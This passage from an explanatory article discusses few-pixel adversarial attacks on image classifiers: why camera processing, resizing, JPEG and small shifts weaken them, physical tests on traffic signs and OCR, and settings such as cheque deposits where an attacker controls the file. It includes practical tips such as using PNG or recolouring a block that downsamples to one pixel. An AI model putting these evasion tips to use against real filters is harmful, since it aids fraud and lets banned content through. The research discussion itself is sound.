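- Most camera sensors measure only one colour at each point, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring points (demosaicing). Together with blur from the lens, this makes it hard for a scene to produce one isolated pixel of an exact colour.
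- Resizing usually blends neighbouring pixels, so it dilutes a small mark just as it dilutes a faulty sensor pixel.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail within small blocks, which can weaken an isolated pixel and spread its effect. Li and colleagues found that JPEG files hindered their attacks to some extent. They used PNG files, which preserve every pixel value.

Small shifts in position can also make an attack fail. In laboratory tests by Vargas and Su, moving a successful pixel change to an adjacent pixel made it fail about two thirds of the time. A small camera movement could have the same effect.

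Physical attacks are still possible. The 2026 review describes a test in which an attack on traffic signs succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles up to 45°, though changes in lighting affected the classifier's confidence. The mark need not be tiny, because if a sign 60 cm wide fills a 32×32 input, one pixel covers nearly 2 cm of the sign in each direction. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) altered a small fraction of the pixels in an image of a word so that Tesseract read it as a word with the opposite meaning, even after the image was printed and scanned.

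An attacker who controls the file can avoid most of these obstacles, for example by saving it as a PNG or recolouring a whole block of pixels that will later become a single pixel. Someone who uploads a banned picture to a website already has the file. Someone who deposits a cheque by phone normally has to photograph it, but Balkanski and colleagues point out that an Android phone can easily be made to submit a stored image instead. Altering a hospital's slides would usually require breaking into its computers or already having access to them.

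None of these studies documents a few-pixel attack outside an experiment. Balkanski and colleagues cite $1.3 billion in losses from US cheque fraud in 2018, but that figure covers fraud of all kinds and is not evidence of altered pixels. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no attack has occurred, because a filter that wrongly accepts an altered picture does not flag the error.
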